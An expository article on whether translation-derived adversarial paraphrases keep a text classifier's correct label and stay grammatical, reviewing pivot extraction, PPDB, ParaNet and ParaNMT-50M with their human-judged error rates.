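# Adversarial paraphrases derived from translation: how often they keep the label and stay grammatical

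## What must a paraphrase preserve to be a fair test of a classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a sentence in a film review. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out sentences, which are labelled sentences not used in training. A high score doesn't show how much the classifier relies on a sentence's meaning and how much on its particular wording. One way to find out is to paraphrase the sentence, putting the same content into other words, and run the classifier again. If the correct label is unchanged but the classifier now gives a different one, the tester has found an error, and the paraphrase counts as an adversarial example.

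Writing paraphrases by hand is slow, so researchers generate them by computer, often with the help of translated text. Two English phrases that translate the same foreign phrase probably mean something similar. A neural network can also learn to reword whole sentences from millions of pairs, each consisting of an English sentence and a machine translation into English of its Czech counterpart. Neither method is reliable. The output may lose a clause or a negation, or may not be normal English, in which case a changed prediction may not be a classifier error.

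### Sentiment and entailment

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network to produce paraphrases with a chosen syntax and used them to attack classifiers for two tasks.

A sentiment classifier labels a sentence as expressing a favourable or unfavourable view. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, many of them complicated and varied in structure. One of them, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", is plainly negative. The network paraphrased it as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The classifier labelled the original correctly and the paraphrase incorrectly. Since the two sentences express the same opinion, the paraphrase seems to be a fair test.

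Textual entailment, also known as natural language inference, concerns a pair of sentences, A and B. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) defines its three labels. A entails B if B must be true when A is true, and contradicts B if B is false whenever A is true. The pair is neutral if A does not settle whether B is true. For example, "Two teams are competing in a football match" entails "Two groups of people are playing football", while a sentence that places a brown horse near a red barrel contradicts one that places it far from the barrel. When Iyyer and colleagues attacked entailment classifiers, they paraphrased A and left B unchanged.

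Their entailment pairs came from SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a dataset of about 10,000 pairs that Marelli and colleagues built from descriptions of photographs and short videos. Marelli's team simplified each description and then altered it in ways with predictable effects. From "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" they made a sentence with a similar meaning (the turtle hunts for food), a contradictory one (it is not hunting for fish) and one that reuses most of the words for a different meaning (a fish hunts for a turtle). Ten people judged each pair, and the majority judgment became its label. The sentences are short and simple, and one team found that checking for negative words alone picks out 86.4% of the contradictions. A classifier could do well on SICK by using a shortcut like that, which helps explain why someone would want to reword the sentences.

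Two larger datasets cover the same task. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. Workers saw the caption of a photograph without the photograph, and each wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure for MultiNLI (MNLI), whose 433,000 pairs span ten genres, from government reports to transcribed telephone calls.

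The "correct" label in these datasets is partly a matter of convention. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but are neutral if they may describe different ones. Tying both sentences to one photograph removes much of this doubt, though some remains. When five annotators judged whether a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella is "a happy woman in a fairy costume", three chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. Where several people labelled the same pair, an individual's label matched the majority label 89.0% of the time in SNLI and 88.7% in MNLI, though the majority included that individual's own vote.

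### The definition

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an input x, and y(x) for the correct label. An altered input x' is an adversarial example for the classifier when three things hold:

- f(x) = y(x): the classifier was right about the original.
- y(x') = y(x): the correct label has not changed. This property is label preservation.
- f(x') ≠ y(x'): the classifier is wrong about the altered input.

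Iyyer and colleagues define an adversarial example as a change that preserves a sentence's label but alters the classifier's prediction. They count successes only among sentences the classifier originally got right, which excludes those it could not handle anyway.

A program can check whether the classifier labels the original x correctly, because the dataset contains y(x), and whether the prediction changes on the paraphrase x'. It cannot check whether the new prediction is wrong, because nobody has labelled x'. Counting a changed prediction as an error therefore assumes that x' has the same label as x.

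Many definitions require some form of similarity to the original text instead of requiring that the correct label stay the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, describe changes that preserve meaning and alter the model's prediction, without mentioning the correct label. For classifiers built on large language models, *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) requires a sentence that keeps the original meaning and that the model misclassifies. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) aims for misclassification and the greatest possible similarity to the original text. These are reasonable working definitions as long as texts that are similar in the required sense also have the same correct label.

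An altered image usually keeps its label, because an attacker can shift the pixels by amounts too small to see and a person still sees the same picture. With text, however, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of words are never entirely indistinguishable. In one of their examples, the attack adds a single letter, so that a review advises the reader to skip "the films" instead of "the film", and the classifier's prediction flips. Anyone can see the added letter, so someone has to decide whether it matters.

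The size of a change is a poor guide to that decision. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) uses a proxy function to measure the distance between the original and altered text, and requires it to stay below a "maximum imperceptibility threshold", a term better suited to images than text. One row of SICK, in the copy on Hugging Face (*sem eval 2014 task 1*), pairs "Four children are doing backbends in the gym" with the same sentence, except that "park" replaces "gym". The pair is labeled neutral, though only one word differs. If both sentences said "park", the first would entail the second.

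### Meaning, label and grammar

It is easy to confuse whether a paraphrase means the same as the original, whether it has the same correct label, and whether it is grammatical. A paraphrase can meet one of these conditions and fail another. An invented example is the review line "The heist goes wrong in Lisbon, and every minute of it is a delight."

| Rewording | Same meaning? | Same sentiment label? | Grammatical? |
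|---|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon heist goes wrong, and all of it is a delight. | yes | yes | yes |
| The heist goes wrong in Madrid, and every minute of it is a delight. | no | yes | yes |
| The heist go wrong in Lisbon, and every minutes of it are a delight. | yes | yes | no |
| The heist goes wrong in Lisbon, and every minute of it is a chore. | no | no | yes |

The Madrid version is a bad paraphrase because it changes the city, but it is still a fair test of a sentiment classifier. The city has no bearing on whether the reviewer enjoyed the film, so a classifier that changes its label to "negative" has made an error.

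The same change alters the label in an entailment task where sentence B is "The heist goes wrong in Portugal". The Lisbon version entails B, but the Madrid version contradicts it, or leaves it open if the two sentences may concern different heists. Label preservation therefore depends on the task as well as the rewording, so the same paraphrase can be fair for one classifier and unfair for another.

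Morris and colleagues treat it as a general rule that a paraphrase with the same meaning keeps the same label, but they give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Sentiment and entailment labels depend on content, so a paraphrase with exactly the same meaning should keep them. Automatic paraphrases are seldom exact, however, and in entailment a slight shift of meaning can change the label.

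For sentiment, a study that counts paraphrases with the same meaning should therefore find fewer than one that counts paraphrases with the same label, even among the same sentences. The wording of the question matters too. Morris and colleagues object to asking people how "similar" two sentences are, because people may call sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They prefer to ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and accept a change if its average rating is at least 4.

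Grammar also matters because a paraphrase test is meant to measure how a classifier treats the same content in different, normal English. A garbled sentence can still have an obvious label, as the third row of the table shows, and a classifier that gets it wrong has made a real error. But the garbling may have caused the error, which would make it weak evidence of how the classifier would treat a grammatical paraphrase.

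A fair test should check whether the paraphrase introduced grammatical errors, not whether its grammar is perfect, because many of the originals would fail that standard. SNLI contains caption-style fragments with no verb. *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020) describes a large number of MNLI sentences as ungrammatical or loosely structured. Williams and colleagues likewise report that an automatic parser found a complete sentence in 97% of the first sentences from travel guides but only 71% of those from telephone calls. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) counts both the errors in the altered text and those that the original did not have.

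### Four constraints

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks on text classifiers but had no common standard of success, and Morris and colleagues proposed one. In their definition, a successful attack changes a correctly classified input to achieve some goal, usually a wrong label, while satisfying a set of constraints. They group the constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with changes that spoil Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

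- **Semantics.** The altered text keeps the meaning of the original. "A winter's day" does not.
- **Grammaticality.** The change does not make the text less grammatical, as "Shall I compares thee" would.
- **Overlap.** The two texts stay close as strings of characters. One measure is edit distance, roughly the number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Writing "5umm3r's" for "summer's", with similar damage elsewhere in the line, breaks the constraint.
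- **Non-suspicion.** A reader would not suspect that somebody had altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" has the right meaning and acceptable grammar, but it mixes two periods of English.

An attacker does not need to satisfy all four. Edit distance is mainly useful to attackers who misspell words. Suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that passes in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper. Sometimes suspicion does not matter. For example, people who download an illegally copied document know that someone has tampered with it and do not mind.

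In their table of attacks, Morris and colleagues exempt general paraphrase from the edit-distance constraint but hold it to the other three. They place the work of both Iyyer and Ribeiro in this category. The exemption makes sense. The reworded sentence about the suffering child keeps nearly every word of the original, but its edit distance is large because a whole clause has moved to the front.

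That table records what each attack is meant to achieve. Morris and colleagues reason that paraphrases preserve meaning by definition, and that systems designed to produce perfect paraphrases are implicitly subject to the constraints of grammaticality and non-suspicion. Whether the output meets these aims has to be tested. For attacks that swap individual words, *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites several works that found that meaning often changes even when the attack includes a check to preserve it.

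None of the four constraints directly requires a paraphrase to keep the correct label. Many attackers use the semantics constraint for this purpose. For sentiment, that constraint is stricter than necessary because it rules out the Madrid sentence.

### When the changed answer is correct

If the correct label changes along with the wording, a classifier that changes its answer may be right. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes this problem in attacks that append the same short text, a "universal trigger", to many inputs. In entailment tasks, the trigger also changes the meaning of the input and the model's prediction remains correct, so the attack only appears to succeed.

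Suppose a sentiment classifier with two possible labels is right about 100 sentences and changes its answer on a paraphrase of each. If 25 of the paraphrases reversed the sentiment, the classifier is right about those 25, because only one other answer was possible. It has made 75 errors, and the attack's validity, the share of supposed adversarial examples to which human judges give the original's label, is 75%. With three labels, the classifier could be right about some of the 25 and wrong about others. For example, if paraphrasing changes a sentence pair from entailment to neutral and the classifier answers "contradiction", that is still an error, but not the one the attacker claims. Some paraphrases have no clear label, so no answer to them is right or wrong.

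A search for changed predictions also misses errors in which the paraphrase changes the correct label but the classifier keeps its old answer.

Human judges can settle most of these cases, and Iyyer and colleagues used them because a paraphrase might have lost an informative clause or a negation. But judges also disagree about some unaltered sentences, as the figures for SNLI and MNLI show, so a validity somewhat below 100% need not mean that the paraphrasing did any harm. The remedy is to have people label the originals too. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* does this, and treats a statistical difference between people's accuracy on the original and altered texts as a sign that a significant portion of the altered texts are invalid.

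## How are paraphrases extracted from aligned translations, and how many are wrong?

Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005), in *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, showed how to find English paraphrases in translated text. Their method replaces a short phrase, such as "under control" with "in check", and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It needs a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Earlier researchers had often looked for paraphrases in two English versions of the same text, such as two translations of a French novel, but few such pairs exist. Bilingual text is much more common. Bannard and Callison-Burch used the German and English sides of Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings.

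Researchers call the method pivoting, because a shared German phrase links the two English ones.

### From sentence pairs to candidate paraphrases

A parallel corpus pairs sentences with their translations but doesn't mark which words correspond, so the method begins with word alignment, which links words in a sentence to the corresponding words in its translation. A program called Giza++ estimates these links from statistics over the whole corpus. If "kontrolle" often appears in sentences whose translations contain "control", the program will tend to link the two words.

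The procedure then extracts phrase pairs from the links. A run of English words and a run of German words form a pair if at least one link joins them and no link leads from a word inside one run to a word outside the other. If a word with no link is at the edge of a phrase, the procedure extracts the phrase both with and without it.

The last step is pivoting through a shared translation. In Europarl, "under control" appears in one English sentence about costs and "in check" appears in another. The German has "unter kontrolle" in both places, so "in check" becomes a candidate paraphrase of "under control". A search of the whole corpus often finds several candidates. For "under control", it also found "checked", "curb", "curbed", "limit" and "slow down".

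### Ranking the candidates

Write e1 for the original phrase, e2 for a candidate paraphrase and f for a foreign phrase. Bannard and Callison-Burch score each candidate by

p(e2|e1) = Σ_f p(f|e1) × p(e2|f)

Here p(f|e1) is the share of e1's alignments that are with f, and p(e2|f) is the share of f's alignments that are with e2. The sum runs over every foreign phrase f that aligns with e1. The score is the probability of getting e2 by translating e1 into German and back into English, choosing each translation in proportion to its alignment count.

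As an example with invented counts, suppose "under control" occurs ten times and aligns eight times with "unter kontrolle" and twice with "im griff". Across the corpus, "unter kontrolle" occurs 40 times and "im griff" 20 times.

| German phrase | Share of "under control" | Share aligned with "in check" | Share aligned with "curb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| unter kontrolle | 8/10 = 0.8 | 10/40 = 0.25 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
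| im griff | 2/10 = 0.2 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 0/20 = 0 |

The score for "in check" is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.22. The score for "curb" is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24, so "curb" ranks higher.

One of Bannard and Callison-Burch's test sentences described a situation as "under control" in terms of security. Substituting the winning candidate gives "This situation is curb in terms of security", which is ungrammatical. Their judges accepted "in check", "checked" and "curbed" in this sentence and rejected "curb", "limit" and "slow down". The formula does not take the sentence into account, so it gives the same answer wherever "under control" occurs. It also assumes that how a German phrase translates back into English does not depend on which English phrase the search started from.

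Even the best candidate can have a low score. In his doctoral thesis, *Paraphrasing and Translation*, Callison-Burch (2007) works through the counts for "military force" in 30,000 German-English sentence pairs. The phrase itself has a probability of 0.588, but the method excludes it. The best remaining candidate is "force" with 0.158, followed by "forces" with 0.096. "Forces" seems like a good paraphrase but is ungrammatical with a singular verb, as in "The invading forces is attacking civilians".

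### How often the judges accepted the result

Bannard and Callison-Burch tested the method on 46 phrases of two to four words, such as "green light", "sooner or later" and "at work". They chose the phrases at random from those that appear both in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of word senses, and more than once in the first 50,000 sentences of their corpus. They substituted the candidate paraphrases into two to ten sentences containing each phrase, producing 1,366 different new sentences from 289 originals. Two native speakers of English judged whether each new sentence kept the meaning of the original phrase and whether it was still grammatical. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.605, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

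Using several sentences per phrase was important because a paraphrase can be right in one and wrong in another. One judge, whose scores Callison-Burch prints, rated "working" a good replacement for "at work" in a sentence about criminal activity being at work, but a bad one in a sentence about relationships "in the family, at work, and in society".

The standard for a correct paraphrase was lenient. According to the thesis, the judges rated meaning and fluency from 1 to 5, and a 3 was enough on each scale. A 3 for meaning meant that the sentence kept "much" of the original meaning, and a 3 for fluency meant that it read as "non-native English". One sentence that passed had "took place" in place of "at work", which produced "the violent disintegration took place in the Balkans". Callison-Burch also concedes that the meaning scale does not penalize added information, as when "military force"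 replaces "force". That addition would matter in an entailment test if sentence B says that the force was military.

To separate errors caused by pivoting from errors caused by the alignment program, people corrected the alignments for the test phrases in a sample of 50,000 sentence pairs. The last two columns below were calculated by subtraction.

| Alignments | Meaning and grammar right | Meaning right | Only grammar wrong | Meaning wrong |
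|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.9% | 84.7% | 9.8% | 15.3% |
| Automatic | 48.9% | 64.5% | 15.6% | 35.5% |

A quarter of the paraphrases failed with hand-corrected alignments, and just over half failed with automatic ones, which are the only practical kind for a large corpus. Many of the extra errors come from phrases that are one word too short. The best paraphrase of "green light" was "go-ahead" with hand-corrected alignments but "ahead" with automatic ones, so a report would "give the ahead" to some spending. "A specific NATO military action" became "a specific NATO military".

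With automatic alignments, 51.1% of the paraphrases failed. A little under a third of these failures (15.6 percentage points) were purely grammatical. In the rest, the judges found that the meaning had changed too much, whether or not the sentence was also ungrammatical. Bannard and Callison-Burch comment that the method seems to select phrases that have the correct meaning but are ungrammatical in context, which describes only the first group.

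### Three attempts to improve the choice

Bannard and Callison-Burch tried three ways of choosing better paraphrases from automatic alignments. One was to pivot through French, Italian and Spanish as well as German, because a mistaken alignment in one language may not recur in another.

Another was to add a language model, which estimates how probable a sequence of words is in English. Theirs used sequences of three words and was trained on the English side of Europarl. Such a model should give "situation is curb" a low score, so the combined ranking depends partly on the surrounding sentence.

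The third was to control for word sense. The phrase "at work" can mean "at the workplace" or "in operation", and the formula mixes paraphrases of both. Callison-Burch gives the example of "bank" and its French translations. Pooling all the counts makes "banking" the best paraphrase, even for the bank of a river, while counting only the river sense makes it "shore". In the experiment, Bannard and Callison-Burch used the German translation of each test sentence to identify the sense, and considered only paraphrases that shared the German phrase used there.

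The table gives the results with and without the language model. The last column comes from Callison-Burch's thesis, whose other figures differ from the paper's by less than one percentage point.

| Method | Both right | Both right, with language model | Meaning right | Meaning right, with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German only | 48.9% | 55.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| Four languages | 55.0% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 63.5% |
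| German only, sense controlled | 57.0% | 61.9% | 70.4% | 70.5% |

Using more languages raised the overall score by about six points but hardly affected how often paraphrases kept the meaning. Sense control improved both and, combined with the language model, gave the best result, 61.9%. But it relied on German translations of the test sentences, which were available because the sentences came from Europarl. Somebody testing a classifier on English film reviews wouldn't normally have translations, so a program would have to work out the sense from the English alone.

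The language model improved the overall score in every row, but with German alone it lowered the score for meaning. Callison-Burch gives an example in which faulty alignments make "on" a candidate paraphrase for "on average". The language model scores it highly in "This leads on to higher returns", which is good English with a different meaning. Similarly, "the symbol of the red cross" became "the symbol of the cross". A fluency check can rank a wrong phrase that fits the sentence above a correct one that fits less well.

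All these figures are for a single replacement. If a sentence had two replacements, each with an independent 61.9% chance of being right, both would be right 38% of the time.

### Requiring the same syntactic type

Callison-Burch (2008), in *Syntactic Constraints on Paraphrases Extracted from Parallel Corpora*, traced many of the errors to words that are not linked to any word in the other language. In one Spanish-English pair, the English has "to create equal opportunities" where the Spanish has "la igualdad de oportunidades". "To" and "create" have no link, so the procedure pairs "la igualdad" with "equal", "create equal" and "to create equal". Pivoting then treats the three as paraphrases of each other, and replacing "create equal" with "equal" removes the verb from the sentence.

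Callison-Burch ran the 2005 method on 900,000 phrases and obtained 3.7 million paraphrases for 400,000 of them. In 34% of the pairs, one phrase contained the other, and 73% of the top-ranked paraphrases had this error.

To fix this, he required a phrase and its paraphrase to have the same syntactic type. A parser, a program that analyses the grammatical structure of sentences, labelled the English phrases before extraction, so that an adjective, for example, could pair only with another adjective. The original method had produced "equality", "equals", "equally", "the" and "equal rights" as paraphrases of "equal". When "equal" was labelled as an adjective, the constraint removed these and left "same", "fair", "similar" and "equivalent". The share of pairs in which one phrase contained the other fell from 34% to 12% overall, and from 73% to 24% among top-ranked paraphrases.

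Requiring an ordinary grammatical label reduced the number of phrases with any paraphrase from 400,000 to 90,000, because strings such as "create equal" are not complete grammatical units and have no such label. Callison-Burch raised the number to 250,000 by adding compound labels that name what is missing. "Create equal", for example, can be labelled as a verb phrase that lacks the rest of its object.

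For the evaluation, he extracted paraphrases from ten Europarl language pairs and substituted them for 380 phrases in news commentary. Half of the phrases he originally sampled were complete grammatical units and half were arbitrary strings of words. Annotators scored meaning and grammar from 1 to 5. A 3 was still a pass for meaning, but grammar now needed a 4, so a single agreement error was enough to fail a sentence. When two annotators scored the same item, they agreed 80% of the time on whether it passed.

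| Method | Sentences with a paraphrase | Meaning right | Grammar right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 method | 1,194 | 56% | 35% | 30% |
| 2005 method with language model | 1,194 | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Same type at extraction, with language model | 1,142 | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| Same type at extraction and in the test sentence, with language model | 876 | 61% | 68% | 55% |

The share with both right rose from 30% to 55%, but part of that gain comes from the language model. Callison-Burch's headline figure is a gain of 19 percentage points, from 36% to 55%, when both methods use the language model.

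The last row covers fewer sentences because often no candidate had the type the sentence required. If the omitted sentences were harder than average, leaving them out explains part of the improvement. Imposing the requirement only at extraction gives a lower success rate but more correct sentences in total, about 570 compared with about 480.

Nearly all of the improvement is in grammar. The share of grammatical sentences rose from 35% to 68%, while the share with the right meaning rose only from 56% to 61%. By subtraction, sentences with good grammar but the wrong meaning, which a grammar check would not catch, grew from 5% to 13% of the total.

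The 2005 method did much worse here than in its original evaluation, where it reached 55.0% with four languages. Callison-Burch suggests this is because the test sentences now came from news commentary rather than the parliamentary text that supplied the paraphrases, and because the phrases were random strings rather than dictionary entries. The stricter pass mark for grammar probably contributed too. Film reviews and photo captions are also unlike parliamentary debates, so the lower figures may be the better guide to how Europarl paraphrases would do in sentiment and entailment datasets.

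### The Paraphrase Database

Several groups had extracted paraphrases by pivoting, but the first officially released collection was the Paraphrase Database, which Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013) presented in *PPDB*. They combined Europarl with United Nations documents, film subtitles, newswire and other bilingual texts, for a total of more than 106 million sentence pairs, over 2 billion English words and 22 pivot languages. They treated the pivot languages as a single non-English language, so that the 2005 formula applied without change, and still required a phrase and its paraphrase to share a syntactic label.

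The English part of the first release had 221.4 million entries, 52 million of which pair an expression with itself. The other 169.6 million are 7.6 million paraphrases of single words, 68.4 million of longer phrases and 93.6 million patterns with slots. One pattern turns "the X of Y" into "the Y's X" when Y is a plural noun, so "the vote of members" would become "the members' vote".

The method finds "imprisoned" as a paraphrase of "thrown into jail" because both align with the German "festgenommen". It also finds "arrested", "detained", "locked up" and "taken into custody". Some of the other phrases it finds are wrong because of misalignment or a different syntactic type. Ganitkevitch and colleagues count "arrested" as a good paraphrase, though an arrested person doesn't always go to jail.

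Ganitkevitch and colleagues also measured distributional similarity, which is how similar the contexts of two phrases are. For each phrase, they counted contextual features, such as the words to its left and right, and arranged the counts as a vector. The similarity of two phrases is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Used alone, this measure can give high scores to phrases that describe related but different events. An older system based on it produced "interrogated" and "prosecuted" as paraphrases of "thrown into prison". Pivoting rarely produces such errors, so they used similarity as an additional score for pairs that pivoting had already found.

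The developers then ranked the pairs by a weighted sum, where a lower total was better. The sum included the negative logarithms of the paraphrase probability in both directions, with and without the syntactic label. It also included two smaller terms for how probable the label was given each phrase, and a heavily weighted penalty for pairs that were rare in the data. The developers had chosen the weights by hand.

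The ranking divides PPDB into six sizes, from S to XXXL. S contains only the best-scoring pairs. Larger sizes add lower-scoring pairs, up to XXXL, which contains every pair and has the lowest average quality. Anyone who takes replacements from PPDB, for example to attack a classifier, therefore has to choose between having more paraphrases and having more reliable ones.

The ranking was only a rough guide to quality. Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues tested it for *PPDB 2.0*, the second release, in 2015. They had people rate 26,455 pairs from the database on a scale from 1 to 5, with five people for each pair, and averaged the ratings. They compared various automatic scores with these averages by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The plain probability from 2005 and the hand-weighted formula both had a correlation of 0.41 with the human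 ratings, so by this measure the formula's extra terms did not improve the ranking.

Pavlick and colleagues replaced the formula with a statistical model fitted to the human ratings. The model used the 33 scores that PPDB already stored for each pair and 176 new ones, including measures of word overlap and information from WordNet. On phrases not used in the fitting, the correlation rose to 0.71.

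For example, the old ranking for "berries" put "embayments" first and "racks" third, probably because the French word "baie" can mean a berry, a bay or an equipment rack. The new ranking begins with "strawberries", "raspberries", "blueberries" and "blackberries". These are better, but none of them means the same as "berries", and PPDB 2.0 marks them as more specific terms, using entailment labels developed in *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*.

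A well-ranked list can still contain many bad paraphrases. Pavlick and colleagues also had people rate every paraphrase that PPDB lists for 100 phrases from Wikipedia. Only 16% had an average rating of at least 3, 4% averaged at least 4, and 1% averaged at least 4.5.

Paraphrases at the top of the list are much better. Pavlick and colleagues measured how far down the first good paraphrase appears, with a score of 1 if it is always first and 0.5 if it is always second. With 3 as the pass mark, the new ranking scored 0.95 and the old one 0.86. With 4.5 as the pass mark, which is closer to real equivalence, the scores were 0.61 and 0.53. The share of first-ranked paraphrases that passed at 3 rose by 17 percentage points. An attacker who used only the first entry would benefit from this, but one who kept trying entries until the classifier changed its answer would soon reach the part of the list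 where most paraphrases are wrong.

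## How do encoder-decoder models write paraphrases of whole sentences?

A phrase table, the list of phrase pairs used in pivoting, provides replacements for a few words at a time, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the table with neural networks. Their system, ParaNet, still pivots, but it translates a whole English sentence into another language and then back into English.

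Each translation network is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder reads the source sentence in both directions and produces a vector for each word that also reflects the words around it. The decoder writes the translation one word at a time. Before each word, it computes a weight for every source word, a step known as attention, and averages the encoder's vectors using those weights. From this average and the words already written, it computes a probability for every possible next word. The probability of a whole translation Y of a source sentence X is the product of the probabilities of its words:

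P(Y|X) = Π_t P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, X)

Each word depends on the whole source sentence and every word before it, so a neural decoder should give "curb" a very low probability after "This situation is".

### One pivot or several

The simplest version translates the English sentence E1 into a single French sentence F, then translates F back into English. The second network receives only F, so the probability of a paraphrase E2 is P(E2|F). It cannot recover anything F leaves out. For example, the French "son frère" can mean "his brother" or "her brother", so a sentence about a woman's brother may come back as one about a man's.

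To reduce this risk, Mallinson and colleagues kept several French translations, F1 to FK, and translated them back together. At each position, the decoder computes the probabilities of the next word separately for each French sentence and then combines them:

P(next word is w) = Σ_i P(F_i|E1) × P(w | words so far, F_i)

The weight P(F_i|E1) is the probability that the first network gave to translation F_i, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two French translations have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and that the decoder has written "The weather is". Using the more probable translation, the decoder gives "lovely" a probability of 0.5 and "great" 0.2. Using the other, it gives them 0.1 and 0.6. The combined probabilities are 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.40 for "lovely" and 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "great". ParaNet combines the pivots at every word,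 whereas the 2005 formula combines them once for a whole phrase. To use several languages, ParaNet repeats this calculation for each language and averages the results.

Mallinson and colleagues compared ParaNet's probabilities with the human ratings that Pavlick's team had collected for PPDB 2.0. With a single pivot, the rank correlation was about 0.3 for each of French, German and Czech. With 200 pivots, it rose to 0.46 for French, 0.49 for German and 0.52 for Czech. The 2005 formula had scored 0.41 on the same ratings. Most of the benefit came from having more translations in the same language, since the best combination of languages, German and Czech, reached only 0.53.

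When ParaNet generated paraphrases instead of scoring them, combining languages did slightly worse than using one. Mallinson and colleagues tested the German version on 300 sentences, 100 each from translated Chinese news, a Jules Verne novel and questions posted on a website. For each sentence, judges ranked three paraphrases, one from ParaNet, one from an older phrase-based translation system and one written by a person. They ranked them by meaning and fluency, and were told to put trivial changes low. ParaNet had the best average rank, 1.83, ahead of the human paraphrases at 2.00 and the phrase-based system at 2.26. Some human paraphrases of the news and website questions had typing errors and bad grammar, which Mallinson and colleagues think explains the human paraphrases' poor rank. For the novel, the human paraphrases came from a second English translation and ranked ahead of ParaNet's.

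A ranking doesn't show how many paraphrases are correct, and some of the published examples are clearly wrong. In a report on sandstorms, "60% of the land is desert" became "60% of the desert is desert". In another example, President Bush "seemed opposed to this idea" in the original sentence but opposed it in the paraphrase. That could change an entailment label, because someone who seems opposed to an idea may not be.

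### ParaNMT-50M

ParaNet has to translate every new sentence twice. The alternative is to use machine translation once, to create a large set of paraphrase pairs, and then train a model on those pairs to paraphrase English directly. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *PARANMT-50M*, created such a set from CzEng 1.6, a corpus of 51.4 million Czech-English sentence pairs, many of them from film subtitles. They used a translation network to translate the Czech sentences into English and paired each result with the English sentence already in CzEng, so only one sentence in each pair is machine-translated. The work took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

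Wieting and Gimpel chose CzEng for the kind of text it contains. Earlier work by Wieting and others had found that results differed little between Czech, German and French as source languages, but differed a lot between kinds of text. Sentences in CzEng average 13 words, compared with 26 in Europarl, and their structures are more varied. Wieting and Gimpel expected shorter sentences to produce better translations.

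Some of the resulting pairs are close paraphrases, such as "greetings, all!" and "hello everyone!" Others are looser. "So, what's half an hour?" is paired with "half an hour won't kill you", which suits a film scene but turns a question into a statement. "But she doesn't have much of a case" is paired with "but as far as the case goes, she doesn't have much", which could mean something different. A network trained on such pairs will learn loose rewordings as well as close ones.

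### Checking the pairs by hand

To measure how many of the pairs were good, Wieting and Gimpel gave each pair an automatic paraphrase score, the cosine similarity between the average word vectors of its two sentences. They divided the scores into five ranges and took 100 pairs from each. Two experts rated these pairs on two separate scales from 1 to 3.

A paraphrase strength rating of 3 meant that the sentences had the same meaning, though unimportant details could differ. A 2 meant that they were roughly equivalent but some important information was missing or slightly different, and a 1 meant that they were not equivalent. The fluency rating applied only to the machine translation. A 3 meant that it had no grammatical errors, a 2 meant that it had one or two, and a 1 meant that it had more than two or was not natural English.

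In the table, trigram overlap is the number of three-word sequences the two sentences share, divided by the number in the sentence that has fewer. The last six columns give the number of pairs, out of 100, with each rating.

| Paraphrase score | Pairs (millions) | Mean trigram overlap | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Fluency 1 | Fluency 2 | Fluency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
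| −0.1 to 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 92 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 94 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.02 | 53 | 32 | 15 | 1 | 12 | 87 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9 | 0.07 | 22 | 45 | 33 | 2 | 9 | 89 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14.4 | 0.17 | 1 | 43 | 56 | 11 | 0 | 89 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 18.0 | 0.35 | 1 | 13 | 86 | 3 | 0 | 97 |

In the highest range, 86% of the pairs were strong paraphrases. The sample had only 100 pairs, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

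Wieting and Gimpel estimate that the whole corpus contains about 30 million strong pairs. Multiplying each range's size by its share of 3s gives about 26.5 million, which is 56% of the 47.1 million pairs covered by the ranges in the table. If the same share holds for all 51.4 million pairs in CzEng, the total is about 29 million, close to their estimate.

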